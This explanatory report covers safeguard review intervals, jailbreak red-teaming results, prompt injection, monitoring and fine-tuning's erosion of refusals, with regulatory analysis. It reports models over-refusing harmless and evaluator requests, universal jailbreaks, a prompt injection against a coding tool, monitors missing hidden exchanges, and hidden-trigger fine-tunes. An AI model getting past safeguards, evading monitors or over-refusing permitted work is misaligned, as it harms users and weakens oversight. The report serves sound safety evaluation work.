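Regulators in many countries require a comprehensive safety review of each nuclear plant about every ten years. That interval suits a plant because its main parts age slowly and its operator controls nearly every change to it. Inspections, alarms and incident reports cover the time between reviews. At METR's rate, AI time horizons would grow about ten-billionfold in ten years. This isn't a forecast, but it shows how poorly a ten-year interval would suit AI safeguards.

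Medicines are a closer comparison, because companies keep learning about them after they go on sale. The EU's default schedule requires a safety report every six months for the first two years on the market, yearly for the next two, and every three years after that. Companies report serious side effects separately, within days. The interval between safety reports can lengthen because the drug stays the same while evidence accumulates, and after millions of doses companies have probably found most of the common dangers.

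The early part of that schedule would suit AI safeguards quite well, since a launch exposes them to far more people than any test. The later part would suit them badly, because patients don't try to defeat a drug's safety features and share their methods online. A drug's good record is therefore better evidence of how it will perform next year than a classifier's is. An AI developer could reasonably lengthen the interval for an old model once better models without effective safeguards were freely available, because the old model's safeguards would then prevent little harm.

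### The cost of reviewing too often

Anthropic extended its interval from three months to six to avoid rushed work. In an account of its first year under the policy, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that, before the change, it had finished one round of tests three days late and that the extra time had improved the tests. It found that the three-month schedule had pushed its teams to test frequently at the expense of thoroughness and better methods. This explanation is plausible, because a rushed test can miss a dangerous capability and give everyone false confidence for the next three months, although a company also has an obvious interest in a looser deadline.

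Full reviews also take a lot of work. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August, the part on misaligned models in high-stakes settings alone is more than 60 pages long. Few companies could produce a report like that every month, and few outsiders would read it.

Frequent testing produces more false alarms as well. Suppose a test wrongly reports that a safeguard is failing 5% of the time. A developer that runs the test twice a year has about a 10% chance of at least one false alarm that year, while one that runs it monthly has a 46% chance. If the developer tightened its filters after each false alarm, legitimate users would lose access for no benefit. Staff who had seen several false alarms might also take a real one less seriously.

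OpenAI estimates that its new continuous monitoring system adds roughly 20% to the computing power used by the activity it monitors, though this varies considerably. The tighter security rules that came with the system also left many research projects paused while staff moved them to safer systems. Some of these were safety projects, which OpenAI moved first.

These costs are a reason to run thorough checks less often than quick ones. Automated attacks on the safeguards can run daily, and people can do a short test after each significant update. Slower checks, such as having outside experts spend weeks on a model, fit a three-to-six-month cycle, but can start earlier if a quicker check reveals a serious problem.

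A developer can also slow its releases instead of speeding up its reviews. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company paused the general release of new advanced models in November 2026 so that its safety measures could keep up. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that developers need to slow down enough to manage the risks, but that stopping AI development altogether would be neither feasible nor desirable. A pause in releases gives reviewers time to finish testing one model before customers get the next. Attackers can still work on the models already on sale, so the safeguards on those models need testing as often as before.

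## How can a developer tell whether users can bypass its safeguards?

A developer can test its safeguards to estimate how much skill, time and money it takes to bypass them, but it cannot prove that nobody will. It then has to judge whether that much effort would stop the people it is worried about. If the developer hosts the model, it can keep correcting the estimate, because it sees the traffic and can change the filters at any time.

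### The steps of an evaluation

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* describes a five-step procedure that draws on the Institute's attacks on frontier models before and after release.

The developer starts by stating what the safeguards must prevent, who might attempt it, and what it assumes about those people. A usage policy may forbid users to launch cyberattacks with the model, but a requirement that the safeguards prevent such attacks is much harder to meet. For example, a developer might require its safeguards to stop a lone person with a biology degree, a few thousand dollars and three months from getting detailed help with a biological weapon. This is specific enough for testers to show that the safeguards fail to meet it, whereas "the model must be safe" is too vague to test.

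Next, the developer lists its safeguards. The Institute sorts them into system safeguards, which stop someone who is already using the model; access safeguards, which keep people out; and maintenance safeguards, which keep the other two working over time. The list can also expose gaps, because a company may sell the same model through several routes with different protection on each. In its May 2025 account of the safeguards on Claude Opus 4, for example, Anthropic disclosed that its classifiers do not restrict answers to some users, whom it vets by hand. Attacks on the public chat page do not test the safeguards on those accounts. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, recommends judging safeguards separately for each major way of offering the model.

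The developer then gathers evidence. People can attack the safeguards, automated attackers can do so around the clock, and rerunning a fixed set of harmful prompts can show whether a filter still catches what it used to. The Institute advises using outsiders to collect or assess this evidence. A tester whose account is closed after ten blocked requests will find less than one who can keep trying all week. According to the Frontier Model Forum, many developers therefore give testers at least as much access as they expect attackers to have, for example by raising limits on the number of requests, so that any error is on the cautious side.

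The fourth step is to plan regular reassessments, and the developer decides whether its case is good enough only after that. This order makes sense because the developer has to judge both whether the safeguards work now and whether it would notice if they stopped working. A useful plan also specifies what would make the developer reconsider that decision, as the EU's Code requires of a Model Report. The list might include a new jailbreak, a new tool, or a drop in the hours an expert needs to bypass the safeguards.

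### From test results to a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that the risk from a system is acceptable, with evidence for each claim. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* introduces an example for misuse safeguards. In the example, an imaginary developer pays red-teamers to attack its AI assistant's safeguards and estimates how much effort they need to bypass them. It feeds that estimate into a model of how many people would try to misuse the assistant, how many would give up, and how much harm the rest could do. It repeats the exercise while the assistant is in use, updating its risk estimate as new evidence comes in.

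Suppose 200 people a year would seriously try to get weapons help from a model, and 190 of them would give up if it took more than 20 hours. Red-teamers need 40 hours to find a jailbreak. If each attacker has to find one alone, only the other ten might succeed. If somebody posts a working jailbreak, all 200 could bypass the safeguards within minutes.

Nobody knows the first two numbers well. Developers and outside researchers who build such models estimate them from expert surveys and forecasting exercises, then vary each one to see which changes the answer most. In the invented case, the answer depends mostly on whether the result becomes public and how long it stays usable, and it hardly changes if the search takes 60 hours instead of 40.

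Among company documents, Anthropic's May 2025 account comes close to a real safety case. It explains the design of the safeguards, why the company thought the remaining risk was low enough, and what the company must keep doing to keep it low enough. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a post on the AI Lab Watch blog later that year, judged that Anthropic and OpenAI had published decent evidence that their biological safeguards were fairly robust, though not a full, valid safety case. It found almost no information from Google DeepMind about its safeguards and called xAI's claims dubious.

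### What the classifier tests found

The best-documented tests are of Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, which are filters trained on synthetic examples that a language model writes from a list of permitted and prohibited content (the "constitution"). *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., early 2025) describes the first version. In a two-month bounty programme, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking a prototype. Each could win up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that got all ten forbidden questions answered, but nobody found one.

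The prototype also refused too many harmless requests and needed too much compute, so Anthropic built a more practical version. Of 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts, 86% succeeded without classifiers and 4.4% succeeded with them. Anthropic then tested this kind of system in a week-long public challenge with eight levels. Four people passed every level, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic's follow-up paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), reported a design that needs less compute, in which a light filter screens every exchange and sends only suspicious ones to a heavier filter.

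| Version | Attack | Outcome | Harmless requests refused | Extra computing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prototype | 183 people, over 3,000 hours | No universal jailbreak | Too many for practical use | Too much for practical use |
| Public challenge, February 2025 | 339 people, about 3,700 hours | One universal jailbreak; three others passed every level | 0.38 percentage points more than without classifiers | 23.7% |
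| Successor, January 2026 | About 1,700 hours | One serious vulnerability, no universal jailbreak | 0.05% of real traffic | About 1% |

(The refusal and computing figures in the second row come from Anthropic's own tests of the improved version, not from the challenge.)

The small percentages in the refusal column matter because nearly all traffic is harmless. Out of a million harmless requests, the older version blocks 3,800 (0.38%) and the newer version blocks 500 (0.05%). If users also send ten dangerous requests and the filter catches all ten, the older version blocks 380 harmless requests for each dangerous one, and the newer version blocks 50. A developer can make almost any filter look strong by letting it block more, so readers can learn little from a success rate published without a false-refusal rate. The GovAI report asks companies to publish both, measured against shared benchmarks.

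The developer of Fable 5, for example, chose to block more. Several independent organisations could not fully evaluate the model in June because it refused some of their test prompts or passed them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. According to a chart in *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, it passed on 100% of the prompts from ProgramBench, a programming test.

Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Fable 5.1, describes two-stage filtering for cybersecurity. A probe screens all traffic, and a separate language model examines whatever the probe flags. Outsiders then attacked these filters.

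- Trajectory Labs spent roughly 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests. It found no universal jailbreak and got no complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone.
- 10a Labs sent more than 6,700 automated and manual prompts and got nothing that an attacker could turn into a weapon.
- Gray Swan aimed an automated attacker at 100 harmful questions and 100 dual-use ones. It got useful information on two of the dual-use questions and on none of the harmful ones.

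Trajectory Labs reported 11 possible breaks. Anthropic reviewed the transcripts and concluded that Fable 5.1 had answered only requests its policy allows. In four of the sessions, however, the testers got a working exploit after a second, less capable model supplied the critical steps. Anthropic expects that weaker models could do about as well without Fable 5.1. That may be right, and a developer can check by giving the same testers the same tasks and the same amount of time with only the weaker model. If they succeed less often, Fable 5.1 was contributing to the exploits, even if the policy allowed every answer it gave.

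The same document reports that Fable 5.1 responded safely to 94.67% of single harmful requests through the API and 99.53% on Anthropic's chat site, where standing instructions make it more cautious. It refused none of the harmless requests through the API and 0.34% on the site. Anthropic ran these tests without the classifiers it uses in production, so the 0.34% figure doesn't measure how often customers are wrongly refused. The previous version, Fable 5, had responded safely to 96.94% of harmful requests through the API, so the newer and more capable model was somewhat worse at refusing on its own. A developer that assumed trained refusals carry over from one version to the next would have missed this decline.

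OpenAI has published comparable figures for refusals on its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, where GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. The failure rate therefore fell by about four fifths, from 41% to 8.5%. An attacker who gets past the refusals still faces classifiers and later checks on the account. OpenAI also retested Astra against jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing and ran new automated attacks. Retesting old jailbreaks takes little effort and catches regressions, but a perfect score shows only that those jailbreaks no longer work.

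### How long does an expert need?

The AI Security Institute measures how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak, which is closer to what a developer wants to know. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 compares the biological safeguards of two models released six months apart. The experts needed about ten minutes for the earlier model and more than seven hours for the later one, roughly 40 times as long. They also found universal jailbreaks in every system they tested.

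Hours are a better unit than percentages because a developer can compare them with what an attacker might be willing to spend. At an assumed $150 an hour, the earlier jailbreak cost $25 and the later one a little over $1,000. A government could easily afford either, but the higher cost might deter someone acting on impulse. A person without the experts' skill would presumably need much longer or never succeed.

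The true factor could be very different from 40, though. If each figure comes from one successful search, and discoveries arrive at random at a steady rate, then a success after seven hours is compatible with an average search time of about two hours to about 275 hours. For a success after ten minutes, the range is about three minutes to nearly seven hours. An improvement is still likely, because if the two models were equally hard to break, a gap this large would arise by luck only about one time in 40. Having several teams work separately on each model would narrow the ranges considerably.

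Cybersecurity safeguards have also failed these tests. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the Institute's red-teamers found a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5. It produced prohibited content for every malicious query OpenAI supplied, including in longer sessions where the model acted as an agent. Repeated testing by the same experts is valuable because it shows a trend, but a developer can interrupt the testing by withholding a model. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the Institute, according to Jones's *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (2026).

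### What a run of failures proves

Suppose testers make *n* attempts and all of them fail. If each attempt independently has the same chance *p* of success, the chance that all *n* fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Above some value of *p*, this result would be less than 5% likely. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 to find that value and taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = −3.0. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. This is the 95% upper bound on the success rate, and statisticians call it the rule of three.

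If all 3,000 attempts to bypass the safeguards fail, the upper bound on the success rate is 3/3,000, or one in a thousand. The developer therefore cannot rule out 1,000 successes in a million attempts. The true rate may be far lower, but this test could not show that. Lowering the bound to one in a million would require three million attempts, all unsuccessful.

The rule works for hours as well as attempts. Finding no universal jailbreak in 3,000 hours is consistent with a discovery rate of up to one per 1,000 hours. That is a respectable test result, but it offers little reassurance about a popular product. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) put the model's reach at hundreds of millions of people. If one in 10,000 of a hundred million users spent an hour trying to jailbreak it, they would spend 10,000 hours in total, more than three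 times the length of the test. The upper bound would then allow for ten discoveries.

These estimates make safeguards look stronger than they are, because real attempts are not independent. Attackers learn from each refusal and change their next attempt, so their chance of success rises as they keep trying. They also share jailbreaks that work. If 1,000 people each have a one in a thousand chance of finding a jailbreak and keep their findings to themselves, one of them gets through on average. If whoever succeeds posts the result, there is a 63% chance (1 − 0.999^1000) that at least one person succeeds and all 1,000 can then get through, which raises the average to about 632.

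Testers' attempts are not independent either. People from one firm tend to know the same tricks, and a program that rewords a hundred templates into 10,000 prompts tries fewer than 10,000 distinct attacks. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a case of prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an AI agent reads. This differs from a jailbreak because the user is the victim, but the same arithmetic applies. An outside firm commissioned by Anthropic ran 72 scenarios ten times each against Anthropic's coding tool and recorded no successful attacks. The researcher Johann Rehberger then designed an attack for that particular tool, and it worked about 60 to 80% of the time on a small sample.

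Treating the firm's 720 attempts as independent gives an upper bound of about 0.4% on their success rate. Repeats of one scenario are likely to go the same way, so a more cautious calculation counts only the 72 different attacks and gives a bound of about 4%. Both figures are far below 60%, but they apply only to the scenarios the firm tested.

A developer can learn more from the same testing budget by measuring how many different attackers and approaches it has tried, instead of how many prompts. It can hire teams that do not talk to each other, show them which safeguards blocked them, and pay them for successful bypasses instead of by the hour. It can then report how long each team took to succeed or give up.

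### Between one test and the next

Any test will miss something, so it matters how quickly the developer learns of failures and fixes them. Anthropic runs its standing bug bounty for universal jailbreaks partly to give people a single legitimate place to report jailbreaks that are already public, and partly to test its own monitoring. The second purpose is underrated. A developer never learns how many ordinary users succeed, but it knows afterwards exactly when each bounty hunter did, so it can count how many of those successes its monitors flagged.

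Developers can also learn about bypasses from outside organizations. Anthropic pays outside firms to watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks and leaked passwords. The AI Security Institute began attacking OpenAI's biological safeguards in May 2025. OpenAI describes this collaboration as ongoing and does not tie it to a single launch.

Monitoring requires records. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it required customers to accept 30-day data retention so that it could study jailbreaks after they happened, and it acknowledged that this had real downsides with customers. A company that deletes conversations immediately may stop an attack in progress, but it cannot search past conversations for others who used the same method. A developer can ban the accounts it identifies, though bans work poorly against anyone who can open another account. OpenAI also has a milder option, because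 it trained Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from accounts it considers high-risk.

Reports come in every day, and at the time of the Fable 5 suspension, companies and governments had no agreed way to decide which ones were urgent. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* describes how a hacker claimed a jailbreak shortly after the launch and Anthropic replied that it was not a real one. Officials raised their own concerns in informal talks, and the Commerce Department reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to bar foreign nationals, according to SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*.

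Anthropic has since drafted a severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each step is meant to be several times more serious than the last. Assessors score how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort it takes to use, and how easy it is to find out about. They can set the final rating higher than the total score indicates, but not lower. If the jailbreak adds nothing to existing tools, scoring stops at CJS-0.

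The scale measures how much a jailbreak adds to what users can already get elsewhere, so a jailbreak's rating can change even if the model doesn't. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw before then would have been serious. Every scanner now detects it, so the same output would score zero. This is a reasonable way to judge harm, but it lets a developer leave a known jailbreak unfixed as rival models catch up, and it gives the developer a reason to be generous when testing what those models can do. A duty like the one in SB 1047's early drafts would at least have required the developer to reassess the jailbreak.

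The company retrained Fable 5's filter after researchers at Amazon found the bypass, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic spent about two weeks reviewing the evidence with Amazon and the government, and aimed the new classifier at the behaviour in Amazon's report. It acknowledged that the new filter would interrupt more ordinary coding and debugging. The 99% figure given at the relaunch applies only to the technique Amazon reported, so it is evidence that Anthropic fixed that bypass, but it doesn't show that the filter is strong in general.

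In August, Anthropic loosened Fable 5's biology filter. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how staff rewrote the filter's rules to exempt harmless uses, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, produced new training data and retrained the filter. They then verified that it "would still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research content. A developer that relaxes a safeguard should report both the drop in interruptions and any change in how often dangerous requests get through, but Anthropic gave a number only for the drop in interruptions.

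The time a repair takes can matter as much as the strength of the filter. Suppose a serious jailbreak appears, on average, 60 days after the last one was fixed. If the developer needs 20 days to notice and repair each one, users can bypass the safeguards for 20 days in every 80, or 25% of the time. Making jailbreaks twice as hard to find, so they appear after 120 days, cuts this to 14%. Keeping the original filter but noticing and repairing each jailbreak within three days cuts it to about 5%. Anthropic has promised to begin deploying preliminary fixes immediately once it confirms a jailbreak in the most severe class, and is setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels day and night. It could also eliminate the exposure by switching the model off during repairs, as it did in June, though few companies would be willing to do that twice.

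### Is it enough to make bypasses expensive?

Some people conclude from this record that every safeguard eventually fails, and that a developer should not release a model that would be dangerous without its safeguards. They have plenty of evidence. The Institute had bypassed the safeguards of every system it had tested by the end of 2025, and Anthropic thinks someone will probably find universal jailbreaks eventually. Fixing a flaw does not undo the harm if the first person to exploit it needed only one answer.

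Anthropic replies that safeguards don't have to be perfect. It aims to ensure that jailbreaks either are narrow or take a lot of resources to develop, and to catch successful ones quickly. Testing laboratories similarly rate a safe by how many minutes it resists a skilled person with good tools. A 30-minute rating is acceptable because the alarm should bring someone within half an hour.

If a safeguard only delays attackers, the developer has to notice an attack before the attacker finds a jailbreak and gets something useful from it. The developer often has a chance to catch a cyberattack because the attacker has to return to the model many times. If monitoring has a 10% chance of catching each exchange, an attacker who needs 50 exchanges escapes notice about 0.5% of the time (0.9^50), while one who needs three escapes notice 73% of the time.

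But this calculation again assumes that the monitor's misses are independent. A jailbreak that hides one exchange from the monitor may well hide all 50, in which case the chance of escape is close to 90% however long the attack lasts. A developer that relies on detection therefore has to test it separately from the filters and count what the monitors miss, because having monitors is not evidence that they work. The monitors should preferably use different information, such as payment details and patterns across accounts.

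On balance, it is enough for most misuse, including most cybercrime, that a bypass takes a lot of effort and is likely to be detected, because attackers have other tools and defenders can recover. Where a single success could kill thousands of people, effort and detection are not enough on their own. The developer also needs to limit what a jailbreak can unlock, such as by giving only vetted users access to the dangerous ability or by blocking a whole subject. Anthropic blocked almost all biology when it launched Fable 5. Attackers could still try to beat the filter, but it no longer had to distinguish a vaccine researcher from someone pretending to be one. But until August, people who asked Fable 5 about their blood tests often got an answer from a weaker model instead.

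## What happens when a customer fine-tunes the model?

A customer who fine-tunes a model on ordinary business data can weaken its trained refusals without meaning to. The customer will almost never become legally responsible for the result, because the threshold in European and American rules is roughly a million times the computing power such a job needs. A developer that hosts the modified copy can still keep it reasonably safe, but only if it reevaluates modified copies as well as the original.

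### Why harmless training weakens refusals

Qi and colleagues found in 2023 that fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the training data are harmless. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, measured how often this happens. They took the position of a company that fine-tunes models for its customers, and made 138 fine-tuned copies of eight open-weight chat models using five harmless datasets. They sent each copy 288 harmful requests, and in 84 of the copies the share answered rose by at least ten percentage points.

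Whether fine-tuning weakened a model's refusals depended heavily on the kind of data. Three datasets contained general requests or coding tasks with helpful answers, and 81 of the 90 copies trained on them had weaker refusals. The other two contained school maths problems and medical exam questions, and they weakened refusals in only 3 of 48 copies. One model, Llama-3.1-8B, originally answered 0.7% of the harmful requests. After a short training run on 1,600 general or coding examples, it answered between 34% and 59%, but after the same number of maths or medical examples, it answered at most 1.4%.

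Fine-tuning on a general dataset probably weakens refusals because nearly every example shows the model answering directly, and none shows it refusing. Cao and colleagues examined the fine-tuned copies with probes trained on the original models. At the end of the user's request, the probes separated harmful requests from harmless ones as well as before, even in copies that answered most of the harmful ones. But at the last point before the answer begins, harmful requests had come to look much more like harmless ones. The copies had kept the information that a request was harmful but were less likely to refuse it. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) also locates the damage on the output side of the model, and argues that this explains both why refusals break and why they can be recovered.

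Developers can't assume that fine-tuning on maths data is safe. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports substantial losses of safety after training on the same collection of maths problems, including in the Llama model whose refusals survived in the other study. Different training settings or tests may explain this. Chance also affects the results. Cao and colleagues trained every combination of model and dataset three times, changing only the random seed, and the three copies typically differed by 5 percentage points in the share of harmful requests they answered. The largest difference was 26 points. In 4 of 40 combinations, some copies counted as weakened and others did not.

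These were fairly small models, with at most 32 billion parameters (weights). The researchers limited each answer to 128 tokens, so their figures measure how readily a copy starts to answer, not whether it could help someone build a weapon. Frontier models may hold up better. In the Qwen3 family, the 32-billion-parameter model lost less than the 8-billion one, but one family is weak evidence for a model thirty times larger.

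### What the developer can still control

A developer that sells fine-tuning can screen the customer's data before training starts. Screening stops people who upload openly harmful examples, but it is likely to miss a harmless dataset that happens to weaken refusals, and it also misses some deliberate misuse. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) cites research on malicious training sets in which every example looks innocuous, and other work showing that some harmless examples do more damage than others. Passing the screen is therefore weak evidence that the fine-tuned model is safe.

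The developer can also change the training itself. The method in *RefusalGuard* aims to avoid changing much in the parts of the model responsible for refusing. When models were fine-tuned on the maths problems, it preserved safety much better than standard fine-tuning, and the models remained competitive at maths. Because the developer runs the training software on its own servers, it could apply such a method to every job without asking customers to do anything.

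Whatever method it uses, the developer can test each copy before the customer gets access. The test doesn't need many requests. Suppose the original model answers 1% of harmful requests and a damaged copy answers 11%. If the developer sends each copy 100 harmful requests and holds back any copy that answers five or more, it will catch about 99% of the damaged copies and wrongly hold back about 0.3% of the sound ones. It has to repeat the test each time a customer retrains, even on the same data, because results vary between seeds. The test mainly protects against accidents. A customer could deliberately train a copy to behave well until some hidden condition is met, and a routine check would probably miss this.

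Classifiers are separate from the model's weights, so fine-tuning does not change them. They become the main defence once the model's refusals have weakened, so the developer should not let customers switch them off for modified copies.

Probes need more care, because fine-tuning changes the internal activity they read. In the copies with weakened refusals, a probe at the last point before the answer missed a median of 39% of harmful requests at its original setting, while a probe at the end of the request missed at most 3%. These were simple research probes, and commercial ones may behave differently. Still, a developer could lose a lot of protection or very little, depending on where its probes read, and it can only find out by testing them on modified copies.

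Finally, the developer can restrict access to fine-tuning by offering it only to vetted customers or by excluding its most capable models. Refusing a customer is easier before training than after the customer has built a product on the fine-tuned model.

A reevaluation of a fine-tuning service should therefore assume that fine-tuning has weakened the model's refusals. Testers should fine-tune some copies of the model on typical customer data and others on data that a malicious customer might choose, then attack the filters around them. They should retest any probes on the same copies. The developer's records should show how many customer copies failed the check before release and what happened to them, since a missing count may mean that the check isn't being run.

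Opening a fine-tuning service on an existing model is an obvious time for a reevaluation, and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework treats it as one. SB 53 does not clearly do so. As reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the law defines "deploy" to include making a model available to others for modification, but a developer must publish a new transparency report only for a new or substantially modified model. Allowing customers to fine-tune an existing model does not make it new or substantially modified, at least until a customer fine-tunes it.

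### Who becomes responsible for a modified copy?

Under the enrolled version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), a person who fine-tuned a covered model became the developer of a new one if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. The original developer kept its duties for lesser modifications, which the bill called "covered model derivatives".

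In the EU, a customer that fine-tunes a model becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a modification as likely to meet this test if it uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. The Commission published the guidelines in July 2025 and still listed that version in May 2026. A customer that becomes a provider by modifying a systemic-risk model takes on the safety duties in Article 55 of the AI Act and must notify the Commission.

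The European Commission's *General FAQ* states the rule more bluntly than the guidelines do. Modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", which the FAQ equates with passing the one-third threshold. Under the guidelines, an official could argue that a low-compute fine-tune that removed a frontier model's refusals had significantly changed its systemic risk. The FAQ leaves little room for that argument. Neither document is legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the point, but the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

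Neither document settles who is responsible for a fine-tuned copy below the threshold. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) infers that the original provider is, unless the customer markets the copy under its own name. This fits the reason the European Commission (2025) gives for holding large modifiers responsible, which is that the original provider could not reasonably foresee how so big a change would affect the risk. A provider that sells fine-tuning can easily foresee that customers will train on their own documents and that refusals may weaken.

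According to a footnote in the guidelines, control of the weights may be an important factor when officials decide whether the provider or the customer modified a model. When customers fine-tune through an API, the weights stay on the developer's servers, under the developer's control. The Commission could therefore treat customers' copies as the developer's own modifications, which would fall under its continuing duty to assess the original model.

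California has no separate threshold for those who modify an existing model. SB 53 counts later fine-tuning together with the original training towards its threshold of 10^26 operations, so a developer cannot stay below it by training in stages. But a "frontier developer" must itself have used, or intend to use, that much computing power, so a customer who does a small amount of fine-tuning on someone else's model probably does not qualify.

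Under that wording, two companies could together produce a frontier model in California without either being a frontier developer. If one company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and another adds 2 × 10^25, the finished model passes the 10^26 threshold, but neither company has used that much itself. Hacker and Holweg's *The regulation of fine-tuning* reports that an EU consultation document addressed the equivalent problem by adding the two amounts together and making the modifier responsible if its work pushed the total over the EU's systemic-risk threshold. The Commission left this out of the section on modifiers in its final guidelines.

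In New York, companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models are not frontier developers, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. According to Governor Hochul's December 2025 signing memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), if an unaffiliated third party has modified a model, the developer's incident report may describe the limits of what the developer knows about the incident.

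This allowance assumes that the original developer still has to file the report. In *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, Berman and Oberfield (2025) read the memo more generously, as allowing developers to qualify their liability by distinguishing what they controlled from what third parties controlled. But the memo's sentence mentions only gaps in knowledge, and a developer that hosts the copy and keeps the training data and logs should have few such gaps.

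### A worked example

Suppose a law firm fine-tunes a frontier model on ten million tokens of its own memos, about as much text as 75 novels. Training takes roughly six operations for each parameter and each token. For a model with a trillion parameters, the job needs

6 × 10^12 × 10^7 = 6 × 10^19 operations.

If the original training took 2 × 10^26 operations, the EU threshold is a third of that, or about 6.7 × 10^25. The firm's fine-tuning job takes about one millionth as many operations as the threshold.

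The same formula applies to the original training, so the number of parameters cancels out when the two are compared, and the Commission's test in effect depends on how much text the modifier used. By this formula, the developer trained the original on about 33 trillion tokens, and the firm would need 11 trillion of its own to cross the threshold.

| Rule | Threshold for a modifier | Text needed to reach it | Multiple of the law firm's job |
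| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | 3 × 10^25 operations, costing more than $10 million | 5 trillion tokens | 500,000 |
| EU guidelines | One third of the original, here 6.7 × 10^25 | 11 trillion tokens | 1.1 million |
| EU guidelines, if the modifier cannot know or estimate the original figure | One third of 10^25, or 3.3 × 10^24 | 560 billion tokens | 56,000 |
| SB 53 | 10^26 operations by the modifier itself | 17 trillion tokens | 1.7 million |

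The third row could apply to many customers of hosted models, because developers often keep their training figures secret. In this example, the threshold for customers who know less about the original model is one-twentieth as high, but still far too high for them to reach.

The Commission reasoned that a single absolute threshold would treat modifiers of different models unequally, because training a large model on a fixed amount of data takes more computing power than training a small one. It also acknowledged that few modifications would currently meet its criterion, called the criterion mainly forward-looking, and left itself room to change it. This reasoning is sensible if the aim is to identify when someone has effectively built a new model, but it has little to do with safeguards. The 1,600 examples that weakened refusals in the smaller models would total 800,000 tokens at 500 tokens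 each, less than a tenth of the tokens in the law firm's memos.

A customer can therefore weaken a model's safeguards with a cheap modification without becoming responsible as a developer. The original developer may still be responsible, but only some of these laws clearly extend its duties to the modified copy.

### The cost phrase in SB 1047

SB 1047 would have covered modified copies more explicitly than SB 53, but its definition of a derivative had a flaw. A fine-tuned copy counted as a derivative if the fine-tuning used no more than 3 × 10^25 operations, "the cost of which" exceeded $10 million. Read literally, this excluded copies whose fine-tuning cost $10 million or less.

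The bill's main threshold paired 10^26 operations with $100 million, which implies a price of one dollar per 10^18 operations. At that price, $10 million buys 10^25 operations, so only fine-tunes between 10^25 and 3 × 10^25 operations would have qualified. The law firm's job would have cost $60 in computing power and fallen outside the definition. If the price of computing had fallen to less than a third of that level, no fine-tune could have qualified, because any that cost over $10 million would have exceeded the operations limit.

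This was probably a drafting mistake. The same cost phrase appears in the definition of a covered model made by fine-tuning, where it makes sense as a minimum, and the drafters may have carried it over. The literal reading is strange because it counts an unmodified copy and a copy with $20 million of fine-tuning as derivatives, but not a copy with $60 of fine-tuning. A court could also have relied on another part of the definition, which included any copy "combined with other software", as almost every model in use is.

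Even on the literal reading, the original developer could not have ignored cheap fine-tuning. Its testing procedure had to cover all post-training modifications, however cheap, and it had to take reasonable measures to prevent unsafe modifications of the covered model itself. This second duty comes close to a rule for running a fine-tuning service safely, and would have supported the kind of data screening and testing described above. But the ban on releasing a dangerous copy and the duty of care over copies both depended on the word "derivative", so a developer accused of neglecting a cheap fine-tune could have argued that neither applied.

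### How to divide the duty

Lowering the compute threshold would make more modifiers responsible for a full safety assessment, but most of them could not carry one out. A law firm has no way to test whether its fine-tuned copy would help someone make a pathogen, and society would not benefit if thousands of firms learned how. The Commission is right to exempt them.

Hacker and Holweg propose a middle course that keeps the one-third line but adds "consequence scanning", a short, structured check of what could go wrong. If the check revealed a major risk, the modifier would become a provider, however little computing power the modification used. Fine-tuning on well-curated industrial data would usually pass, while fine-tuning on hate speech would not. This improves on the compute test because it accounts for the data and the purpose, and it would catch a company that knowingly builds something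 dangerous.

Scanning a customer's plans would help less with accidental damage. A scan of the law firm's plans would find legal memos and a lawful purpose, and the firm would have no reason to expect weaker refusals. Someone has to test the fine-tuned model, and a developer that hosts it can test every customer's copy with the same set of requests.

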